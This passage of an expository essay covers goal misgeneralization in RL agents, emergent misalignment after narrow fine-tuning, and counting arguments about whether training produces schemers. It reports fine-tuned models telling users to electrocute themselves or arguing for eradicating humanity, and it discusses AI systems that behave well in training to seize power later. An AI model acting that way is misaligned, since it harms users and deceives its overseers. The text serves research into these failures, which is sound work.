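The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability under a range of policies that need not pursue any goal. A test of the definition in a small grid world gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a capability failure, in which the agent got stuck after the starting point had moved.

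Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. A little variety is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large area of the training mazes.

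The agents behaved consistently across several seeds. Running to the coin earned the same reward in training as running to the end, so this was not a structural failure. The training data fit both goals, and the runs all learned the wrong one. Retraining with new seeds and looking for disagreement, as D'Amour and colleagues did, would therefore not have revealed the problem. The preference for that goal must come from the inductive bias of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues suspect that training favors goals that are easier to learn.

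Even then, it can be unclear which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it each of the 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

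Runs can also seem to agree on one test and differ on another. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which suggests it had learned the color and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. Most of the first 100 also strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose it and others still chose the gem.

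The likely reason is that the agents receive yellow as a combination of red and green signals. Some seem to have learned to look for the red signal and others for the green one. A choice between a yellow gem and a red line does not clearly separate these two groups, so the agents seemed to share a goal when they did not.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a rare exception. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

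### Predicting a split and predicting a shared error

A small change to the earlier model of shape and background shows how the same training data can lead to either kind of failure. The output is again *w_s s* + *w_b b*, and the label is the shape *s*, which is 1 or −1. The background signal is now three times as strong, so *b* = 3*s* in the training data. Any weights with *w_s* + 3*w_b* = 1 fit the data perfectly.

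Suppose an object with *s* = 1 then appears on the opposite background, *b* = −3. Gradient flow changes *w_b* three times as fast as *w_s*. If the starting weights are *u_s* and *u_b*, the trained model's output for this object is

$$-0.8 + 1.8\,u_s - 0.6\,u_b$$

The correct output is 1. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the outputs stay close to −0.8, and only about one run in 80,000 gets even the sign right. With a standard deviation of 1, about 34% of runs get the sign right. The training loss is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the runs will share an error or disagree on the sign.

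The volume hypothesis is exactly true in this model. Trained weights have the same distribution as weights drawn from the starting distribution and kept only if they fit the data. We can predict from this distribution what almost every run will do if the starting weights are small, but if they are large, it gives only the odds, and predicting a particular run requires its starting weights.

Spin glass methods are best suited to predicting errors that runs share, because they usually calculate properties common to almost all solutions or runs. For example, Barbier and colleagues accurately predicted the error of stuck two-layer networks. A comparable calculation for CoinRun would need a usable description of the game's images and of how the network learns from them.

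When runs reach different solutions, a theory has to predict several outcomes and the probability of each. Sometimes it can at least predict how much the runs will differ. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. In the limit of large networks, all these networks have the same error on ordinary inputs, but any two of them compute functions that differ almost as much as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while barely affecting the others. The theory predicts this vulnerability for every network, but the direction of the harmful shift depends on each network's random weights.

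Comparing runs can show that they disagree, but it can't detect an error they all share. If a fraction *p* of runs learn the intended goal and the rest all learn the same wrong one, two runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, but about 4% when *p* is either 0.98 or 0.02. When runs split, developers can test many of them on unusual inputs and keep one that behaves well. When nearly all runs share an error, there may be no good one to keep, and developers have to change the training itself, for example by moving the coin.

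## Narrow fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it harmful or hostile on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. As with the CoinRun agents, both a narrow and a broad solution fit the training data, and training often finds the broad one. Here, though, researchers have built both solutions and measured them on the same training data.

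### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

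The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight were chosen afterward because they showed interesting behavior, so 6% is probably the fairer figure.

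Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause broad misalignment. The insecure code itself is not enough either, because the misalignment largely disappeared in a second control where the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

### Building the narrow solution

A model could fit such data by behaving badly on one topic and normally on all others. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this narrow solution with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest addition was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The others were LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight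 matrix. The thin matrices had a width, or rank, of 1 or 32.

Mixing in good advice on other topics did not work. Models still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that they learned neither solution well. Turner and colleagues succeeded by penalizing changes elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{medical}} + k\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice about other topics. This divergence is zero if the two models give every word the same probability. The number *k* sets the strength of the penalty.

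| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | Below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong because with a smaller *k*, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained addition. These models had learned the general solution at a strength too low to show in their answers. The narrow models in the comparisons below did not become broadly misaligned when scaled up in the same way.

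### Comparing the two solutions

Turner and colleagues scaled each finished addition by a range of factors to vary its norm, or overall size, and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even at that norm, the general solution had a lower loss.

The two solutions therefore differ in how well they fit the data, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns solutions that fit equally well. A small difference in loss can easily outweigh a difference in volume. In the free-energy formula *F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*, ignoring the λ term, a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example makes a region e⁶⁰ (about 10²⁶) times as probable after 6,000 examples.

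If random changes to the original weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, small changes have a higher probability density than large ones. The general solution's smaller norm would then count in its favor in a volume estimate like Scherlis and Belrose's, which weights each point by its starting probability. But the estimate also depends on how far the low-loss region extends around the solution, which the norm does not measure, so a solution with a smaller norm does not necessarily have a larger volume.

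The second test was robustness to noise. The researchers replaced the trained numbers *x* by

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. At every noise level ε and in all three setups, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. This is close to a measurement of flatness. At a minimum, the average rise for small ε is proportional to the average curvature in the directions of the noise, not to the sharpness. If *y* is as large as *x*, rescaling the two LoRA matrices against each other does not affect the result. However, the narrow solution is a minimum of the total loss, not of the medical loss alone. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the slope at that point instead of its curvature.

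Finally, they removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters both reverted to the general solution. In spin glass terms, the narrow solution lies in the general solution's basin of attraction once the penalty is gone. The test did not measure the size of that basin, because it started only from narrow solutions. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, so training can move a model in either direction.

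In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested a reason the general solution might fit better. A narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and rare failures to do so can add a lot to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the training answer. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. A narrow model gives 0.92 on 99 questions out of 100, but mistakes the last one for a non-medical question and gives 0.001. Its average loss is 0.152, even though it does better on 99 of the 100 questions. The researchers had not tested this idea when they posted it.

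The noise test measures the loss around the finished solutions. Around the original model, the broad change does not follow flat directions. Nadaf measured how a loss based on the model's behavior rises along a set of weight-space directions that broad misalignment uses in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The loss rose as the distance to the power 2.001, as at an ordinary minimum. A degenerate direction, like that of the loss *w*⁴, would give a power of 4. The total curvature along the misalignment directions was about seven times that along randomly chosen ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) similarly treats alignment as depending on a few directions of high curvature.

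A small norm is consistent with steep directions, because a small step in a steep direction changes the model's behavior a lot. Turner and colleagues found that the general solution's predictions differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions.

These measurements explain the preference after the fact, since the researchers already knew which solution training finds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the ICML abstract). No schedule gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. The runs may all have ended in the same minimum, so this is only modest evidence that training can't reach a better one.

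### Replications and exceptions

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds each. In every subject, incorrect advice made the models broadly misaligned and correct advice did not. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively.

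Fine-tuning on insecure code does not reliably produce broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, were misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. On a ten-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 2.06 points worse than the secure-code copy with one seed, but only 0.99 points worse with the other, which was not significant. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67.

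Broad misalignment also came late. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. With one seed, the largest model reached this level by step 8 of 40. Training on insecure code thus seems to pass through a narrow solution without any penalty. But the general solution may already have been present at low strength, as it was in some of Turner and colleagues' models. Scaling up the weight changes from these early checkpoints would test this.

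Even the control with educational code has an exception, Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model. Fine-tuning it on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and fine-tuning it on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from superficial features of the data and tests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and make it resist becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier research had interpreted as a phase transition, appeared in the first stage of training but not in later ones, so it did not consistently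 track behavior. Studies also disagree about whether mixing in harmless data helps, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of that disagreement to the length of the test prompts.

A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in behavior. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different profiles. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so the study does not show how much of this variation is due to chance. A low rate also may not mean that the problem is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common countermeasures can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

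### Personas and rival explanations

The measurements of loss and norm don't explain why broad misalignment is such an efficient solution for a language model. The most popular explanation is that the model learned it in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that request. A person who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

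A numerical example shows how this could favor the broad solution. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.001 to the assistant being malicious in general, 0.000001 to it being malicious only about code, and almost all the rest to it being decent. If both malicious characters are ten times as likely as the decent one to write each insecure example, four examples make the generally malicious character ten times as probable as the decent one. It also remains a thousand times as probable as the narrowly malicious one, because both fit the data equally well. This is the same reasoning as the volume hypothesis, applied to characters instead of weight settings.

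The account also explains the result of the control with educational code, since writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice. But researchers already knew that result when Marks and colleagues proposed the account.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

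Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning by running the original model on identical answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as careful. The differences in the model's activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the directions these differences shared throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, blocking the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment does not show that they are specific to broad misalignment.

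Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the view that fine-tuning switches a model to a generally evil persona. For each test prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data by this measure. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misalignment on average.

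They also questioned whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, by contrast, reports that weight changes from different harmful datasets point in similar directions and that straight low-loss paths connect the resulting models. The choice of datasets may explain the difference.

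Broad generalization can occur even without harmful content. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on artificial sequences in which each task had two possible answers, such as the first or the last item. They arbitrarily called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", and trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere. After fine-tuning on the misaligned answer in one setting, the model also gave it in others, mostly where the task was similar. Raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining widened this spread for a hard task. These results support the idea that pretraining matters, but the structure that pretraining creates need not resemble a human character.

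These explanations are hard to rank because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, the evidence for each comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods. They may also be partly compatible, since a persona could be what makes the general solution efficient.

### What an advance prediction would look like

Some measurements made before fine-tuning help predict its result. The distance in Li and colleagues' study had an average correlation of −0.73 with later harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates the distance's accuracy for single prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Nadaf found that the first training step predicts how much the model's preference for misaligned answers will rise on each prompt, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But much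 of that correlation reflects how easily any training shifts the answers to a given prompt, and the preference also rose on average after training on educational code.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a stricter test. Their forecaster had to predict whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception, when both the model and the dataset were new to it. It learned from 12 weaker models and made predictions for five stronger ones. An AI system read the training data and rated how coherently and how broadly they encouraged bad behavior. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the failure had emerged before and how often the original model showed it.

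The forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not about 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast did so 48% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The forecaster's mean squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.172 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which the failure emerged. This improvement is modest, and the forecasts cover answers to multiple-choice questions, not open conversation.

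This forecaster uses no information about the loss landscape, so it is a natural baseline for a theory that does. Such a theory would have to predict from the original weights and the training data, before fine-tuning, how often runs will end in the narrow solution and how often in the general one. It would also have to predict which prompts will reveal the difference. For the Llama model that became misaligned with only one of two seeds, a good forecast would be a probability, and checking it would take many more runs.

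Researchers could now test Turner and colleagues' explanation in this way. If training favors the solution with lower loss at equal norm, that should be the narrow solution in the seven open models that insecure code did not misalign. Researchers could also take models that nobody has yet fine-tuned on this data, build the narrow and broad solutions in each, record which has lower loss at equal norm, and only then train without the penalty. The explanation would fail if training regularly produced the solution with higher loss.

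## Arguments from counting solutions to the goals AI systems learn

Researchers can test existing models for emergent misalignment, but people who worry about more capable systems have to make their case before those systems exist. One common argument is that many different goals would make a system behave well in training and its developers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce an unintended one. This resembles counting every solution equally, with goals in place of weight settings.

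### Carlsmith's argument about schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a version of the argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within each episode, or round, of training. The argument then has four steps:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It could want gold coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself.
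2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, and collect coins now only to get through training with that goal intact.
3. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith lists the argument's assumptions: the system has goals and understands its situation, many goals would lead to scheming, and schemers do almost as well as possible in training. Even if these are true, Carlsmith doubts the move from step 3 to step 4, because it seems to require that training is equally likely to produce each individual system that earns a high reward.

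Carlsmith compares this argument to guessing where someone will eat by counting restaurants. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but the person prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide. As a made-up example of a preference outweighing a count, suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this ratio, and large training runs have far more. But the steps help only if something in training favors non-schemers. If both kinds of system behave identically in training, the data alone do not favor either. Carlsmith suggests that training might favor non-schemers because scheming requires extra computation.

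Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them. The number of goals still matters, because the conclusion does not depend on the system learning any particular one. A system could also behave well in training because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith takes this possibility much less seriously because it requires that one odd goal.

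### Why the same count would rule out generalization

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorizes its training data can give any answers on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by that reasoning training should almost always produce one.

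Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the training set contains 992 problems. Only about 10^(−185,000,000) of the functions that get those 992 problems right also get at least half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalize to new problems. The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better. Huang and colleagues deliberately trained a network that fit its training data but generalized badly, so we can't assume that networks are unable to compute such functions.

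Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, we could count the six faces or all the possible orientations in space. If every orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

The objection succeeds against the strict argument, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. If a count of solutions is not evidence, we lose a reason to expect schemers but gain no reason to expect anything else. Belrose and Pope need further arguments for their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance of arising spontaneously. One is that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when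 it notices a chance to succeed.

Their evidence that networks generalize also comes mostly from inputs similar to the training data. They cite research showing that performance often carries over to fairly different test sets, but it did not carry over for many of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT or for the CoinRun agents. An argument about goals mainly concerns unfamiliar situations like those in which these models were tested.

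### Weighting the count

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected count. Hubinger's version counts programs or weight settings instead of functions. More programs or weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one, because a short description leaves more of the program free to vary, so this count does not imply that networks fail to generalize. Buzaglo and colleagues used much the same reasoning to explain why randomly drawn weights that fit the data can do well on new inputs.

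A small example shows how the weighting changes the result. Suppose a program has 20 bits, and specifying the intended goal takes 5 of them. The other 15 can have any value, so 32,768 programs have this goal. An unintended goal that takes 12 bits leaves only 8 free, so 256 programs have it. The intended goal is 128 times as common as this unintended one. But if there are 1,000 unintended goals that each take 12 bits, 256,000 programs have one of them, almost eight times as many as have the intended goal.

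The corrected count can therefore favor either schemers or systems with the intended goal, depending on how complicated that goal is and how many alternatives it has. One commenter added that a schemer's goal might need hardly any description, because a program could treat whatever is in some part of its memory as its goal and still behave well in training for strategic reasons. The same commenter pointed out that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which could make scheming less likely if training favors fast programs as well as short ones. Nobody has calculated whether more of a real network's weight settings correspond to schemers or to systems with the intended goal.

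*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem of choosing what to count. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random goal" is as vague as "a random chord" until someone specifies how to choose it.

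One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting, unless the method included very specific information. The post's author answered with an analogy. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs without much difficulty.

Training plays the role of natural selection here, and it also determines the relevant quantity, which is the probability that a training run produces a system with a given goal. This probability exists whether or not we know it, and counting all solutions equally gives only a guess at it.

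### What the solved models add

We can separate the count from the effect of training. Let *N* be the number of solutions of a given kind and *s* the average probability that training ends at any one of them. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{unintended})} = \frac{N_{\text{int}}}{N_{\text{un}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{int}}}{s_{\text{un}}}$$

The strict counting argument sets the last ratio to 1. In Carlsmith's example with 2¹⁰⁰ goals, the intended goal would be more likely than not if training were more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to end at a given solution with that goal as at a given solution without it. Enormous preferences of this kind occur in the solved models. In the binary perceptron, almost all solutions are isolated, yet a stable algorithm that reliably finds solutions almost never finds an isolated one. Its preference for non-isolated solutions outweighs the ratio of isolated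 to non-isolated solutions, even though that ratio grows without limit as the network gets larger.

Counts are sometimes more accurate than this. In phase retrieval, the most numerous minima at a given overlap accurately describe where failed runs get stuck. It is hard to tell in advance which of these cases a large network will resemble.

Even when we know that a count is wrong, we may not know whether training does better or worse than it suggests. In the binary perceptron, the rare solutions that algorithms find make fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions do, so counting underestimates how well the algorithms perform. In the hard cases of the two-layer networks that Barbier and colleagues studied, training got stuck at solutions worse than typical ones, so counting would have overestimated its performance. The solved models therefore undermine the strict argument for bad goals,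 but they don't support the conclusion that training will select good ones. None of the models contains anything like a goal, and "better" here only means fewer errors on inputs of the same kind as the training data.

### Simple shortcuts and complicated values

Singular learning theory offers a more specific reason to worry. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare two solutions. One behaves as the developers intended but is complex. The other is a simple shortcut with a slightly higher loss. From the free-energy formula, they derive that a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

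$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_{\text{int}} - \lambda_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{short}} - L_{\text{int}}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss, and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. With enough data, the intended solution wins. Until then, the learner can prefer the shortcut even if the data specify the intended behavior perfectly.

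The amount of data needed to favor the intended solution over a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose the intended solution's λ is higher by 50. If the shortcut's average loss is higher by 0.0001, the intended solution becomes preferred after about 8 million examples. If the shortcut fails only a tenth as often, its loss is higher by 0.00001 and the switch takes about 92 million examples. A shortcut that fails only in rare situations can therefore remain preferred through a great deal of training. If it never fails on the training data, the two losses are equal and the odds in its favor after *n* examples are roughly *n*⁵⁰, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the shortcut.

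Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think a preference for simpler solutions could work against human values because those values involve many special rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together define exactly one way to behave. A simpler strategy might comply in most cases without reflecting the purpose behind the rules. Compressing a model to run on a phone might make this worse, since compression usually trades some accuracy for simplicity.

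The formula describes Bayesian learning, not SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that SGD can behave similarly. Transformers trained on a regression task first approached a simpler solution and later converged to a more complex one, much as a Bayesian learner would with a growing number of examples. The result supports the idea that training can prefer simple solutions for a while, but here this preference was helpful, because the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one had memorized the training tasks.

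### Whether simplicity favors human values

One participant in an online discussion of free energy and alignment described training as a contest between two forces. One force pulls toward a random choice among all possible minds, as a gas spreads to fill a room, and the other pulls toward minds that behave well in training. On this account, pessimists about AI expect the first force to win, while optimists expect the second to.

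A critic replied that it does not matter whether training is random. Training could be deterministic and always produce the simplest algorithm that fits the training signal, and that algorithm could still pursue something its developers did not want. The problem is that nobody knows which training setups lead to which goals, so the result looks random to us even if it is not.

This is a good reply because many of the failures described earlier were consistent across runs. In the linear model of shape and background, nearly every run with small starting weights made the same mistake.

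Another participant argued that a preference for simplicity has practically no effect on how close a system ends up to human values. This conflicts with Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' view, and the disagreement is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by simplicity. Carlsmith complains that such discussions are often vague about what the word means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use λ. Belrose and Pope point out that a network that memorizes its training data and gives the same answer to every other input could also count as simple, yet training does not usually produce such networks.

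Simplicity may also depend on what a network has already learned. A language model trained on human text can describe human values in detail, so acting on them might require only a small change to its weights. A preference for small changes would then favor human values. But the persona explanation of emergent misalignment implies that the same model has also learned to imitate malicious characters, and acting like them may require an equally small change. Simplicity therefore probably favors some goals over others in any particular case, but which goals it favors depends on the training data and the model's starting point.

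*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses similar uncertainty. According to the paper, networks tend to learn robust high-level concepts, and goals defined in terms of such concepts would extend to longer time horizons. The paper rates the chance that this leads to undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on a system's inductive biases and how people use it.

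### From weights to goals

Spin glass theory describes weights, losses and overlaps, whereas a goal describes what a system does across many situations, including new ones. To predict goals, a theory would have to connect the two. If *m* is something we can measure in a trained network, *b* is its behavior in new situations and *g* is a goal, the connection has the form

$$P(g) = \sum_b P(g\,|\,b) \sum_m P(b\,|\,m)\,P(m)$$

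In the simplest models, physicists can calculate *P*(*m*), the probability that training produces a network with a given value *m* of the overlap or another measured property. In the teacher-student perceptron, they can also predict behavior from *m*, because the overlap with the teacher determines the error rate. In the linear model of shape and background, two weights determine the output for every possible object, so we can tell from the weights which cue the model follows.

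For large networks, we do not know what to measure. Training loss is not enough because it does not determine behavior outside the training data. Sharpness predicted this behavior poorly in the copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues studied. Loss barriers did much better on one language task but worked less well on others. Internal features such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o are more promising because they are more directly related to behavior, but no theory predicts from the training data how strong such a feature will become.

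It is also unclear how to infer a goal from behavior. Belrose and Pope cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's natural environment, most black dots are flies, so both aims lead to the same behavior. Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that goals are just a convenient way to describe patterns of behavior. If so, the number of possible goals depends on how finely we describe behavior, which makes counting them even less meaningful.

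People who make counting arguments about AI goals often seem to imagine that the system has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves whatever goal is in it. Counting would make more sense for such a system, because the slot could hold almost any goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces this design, since the network would have to store information that is useful only for goals it does not have.

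They also argue that a system's behavior would not necessarily match an explicit internal objective. Their example is a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Someone who read the system's internal objective would not have predicted this.

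Describing goals as patterns of behavior makes them easier to study, but it does not solve the original prediction problem. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at dots behave differently when they see a dot that is not a fly. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns in its training data a system will follow in unfamiliar situations.

Developers still find misbehavior by testing finished models. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns found this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that tests are not enough, because two networks can give the same answers in every test while computing them differently. They want researchers to learn how patterns in the data shape a network's internal algorithms, and how those algorithms determine what it does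 outside the tests. They acknowledge that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

Small agents would be a good place to look for such a connection. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, some of the agents trained to reach a yellow line seemed to follow the red part of the color signal and others the green part. A useful measurement would identify these two groups from the agents' weights, before the agents faced new choices. A theory of training would then have to predict, from the maze and the starting weights, how many agents end up in each group.
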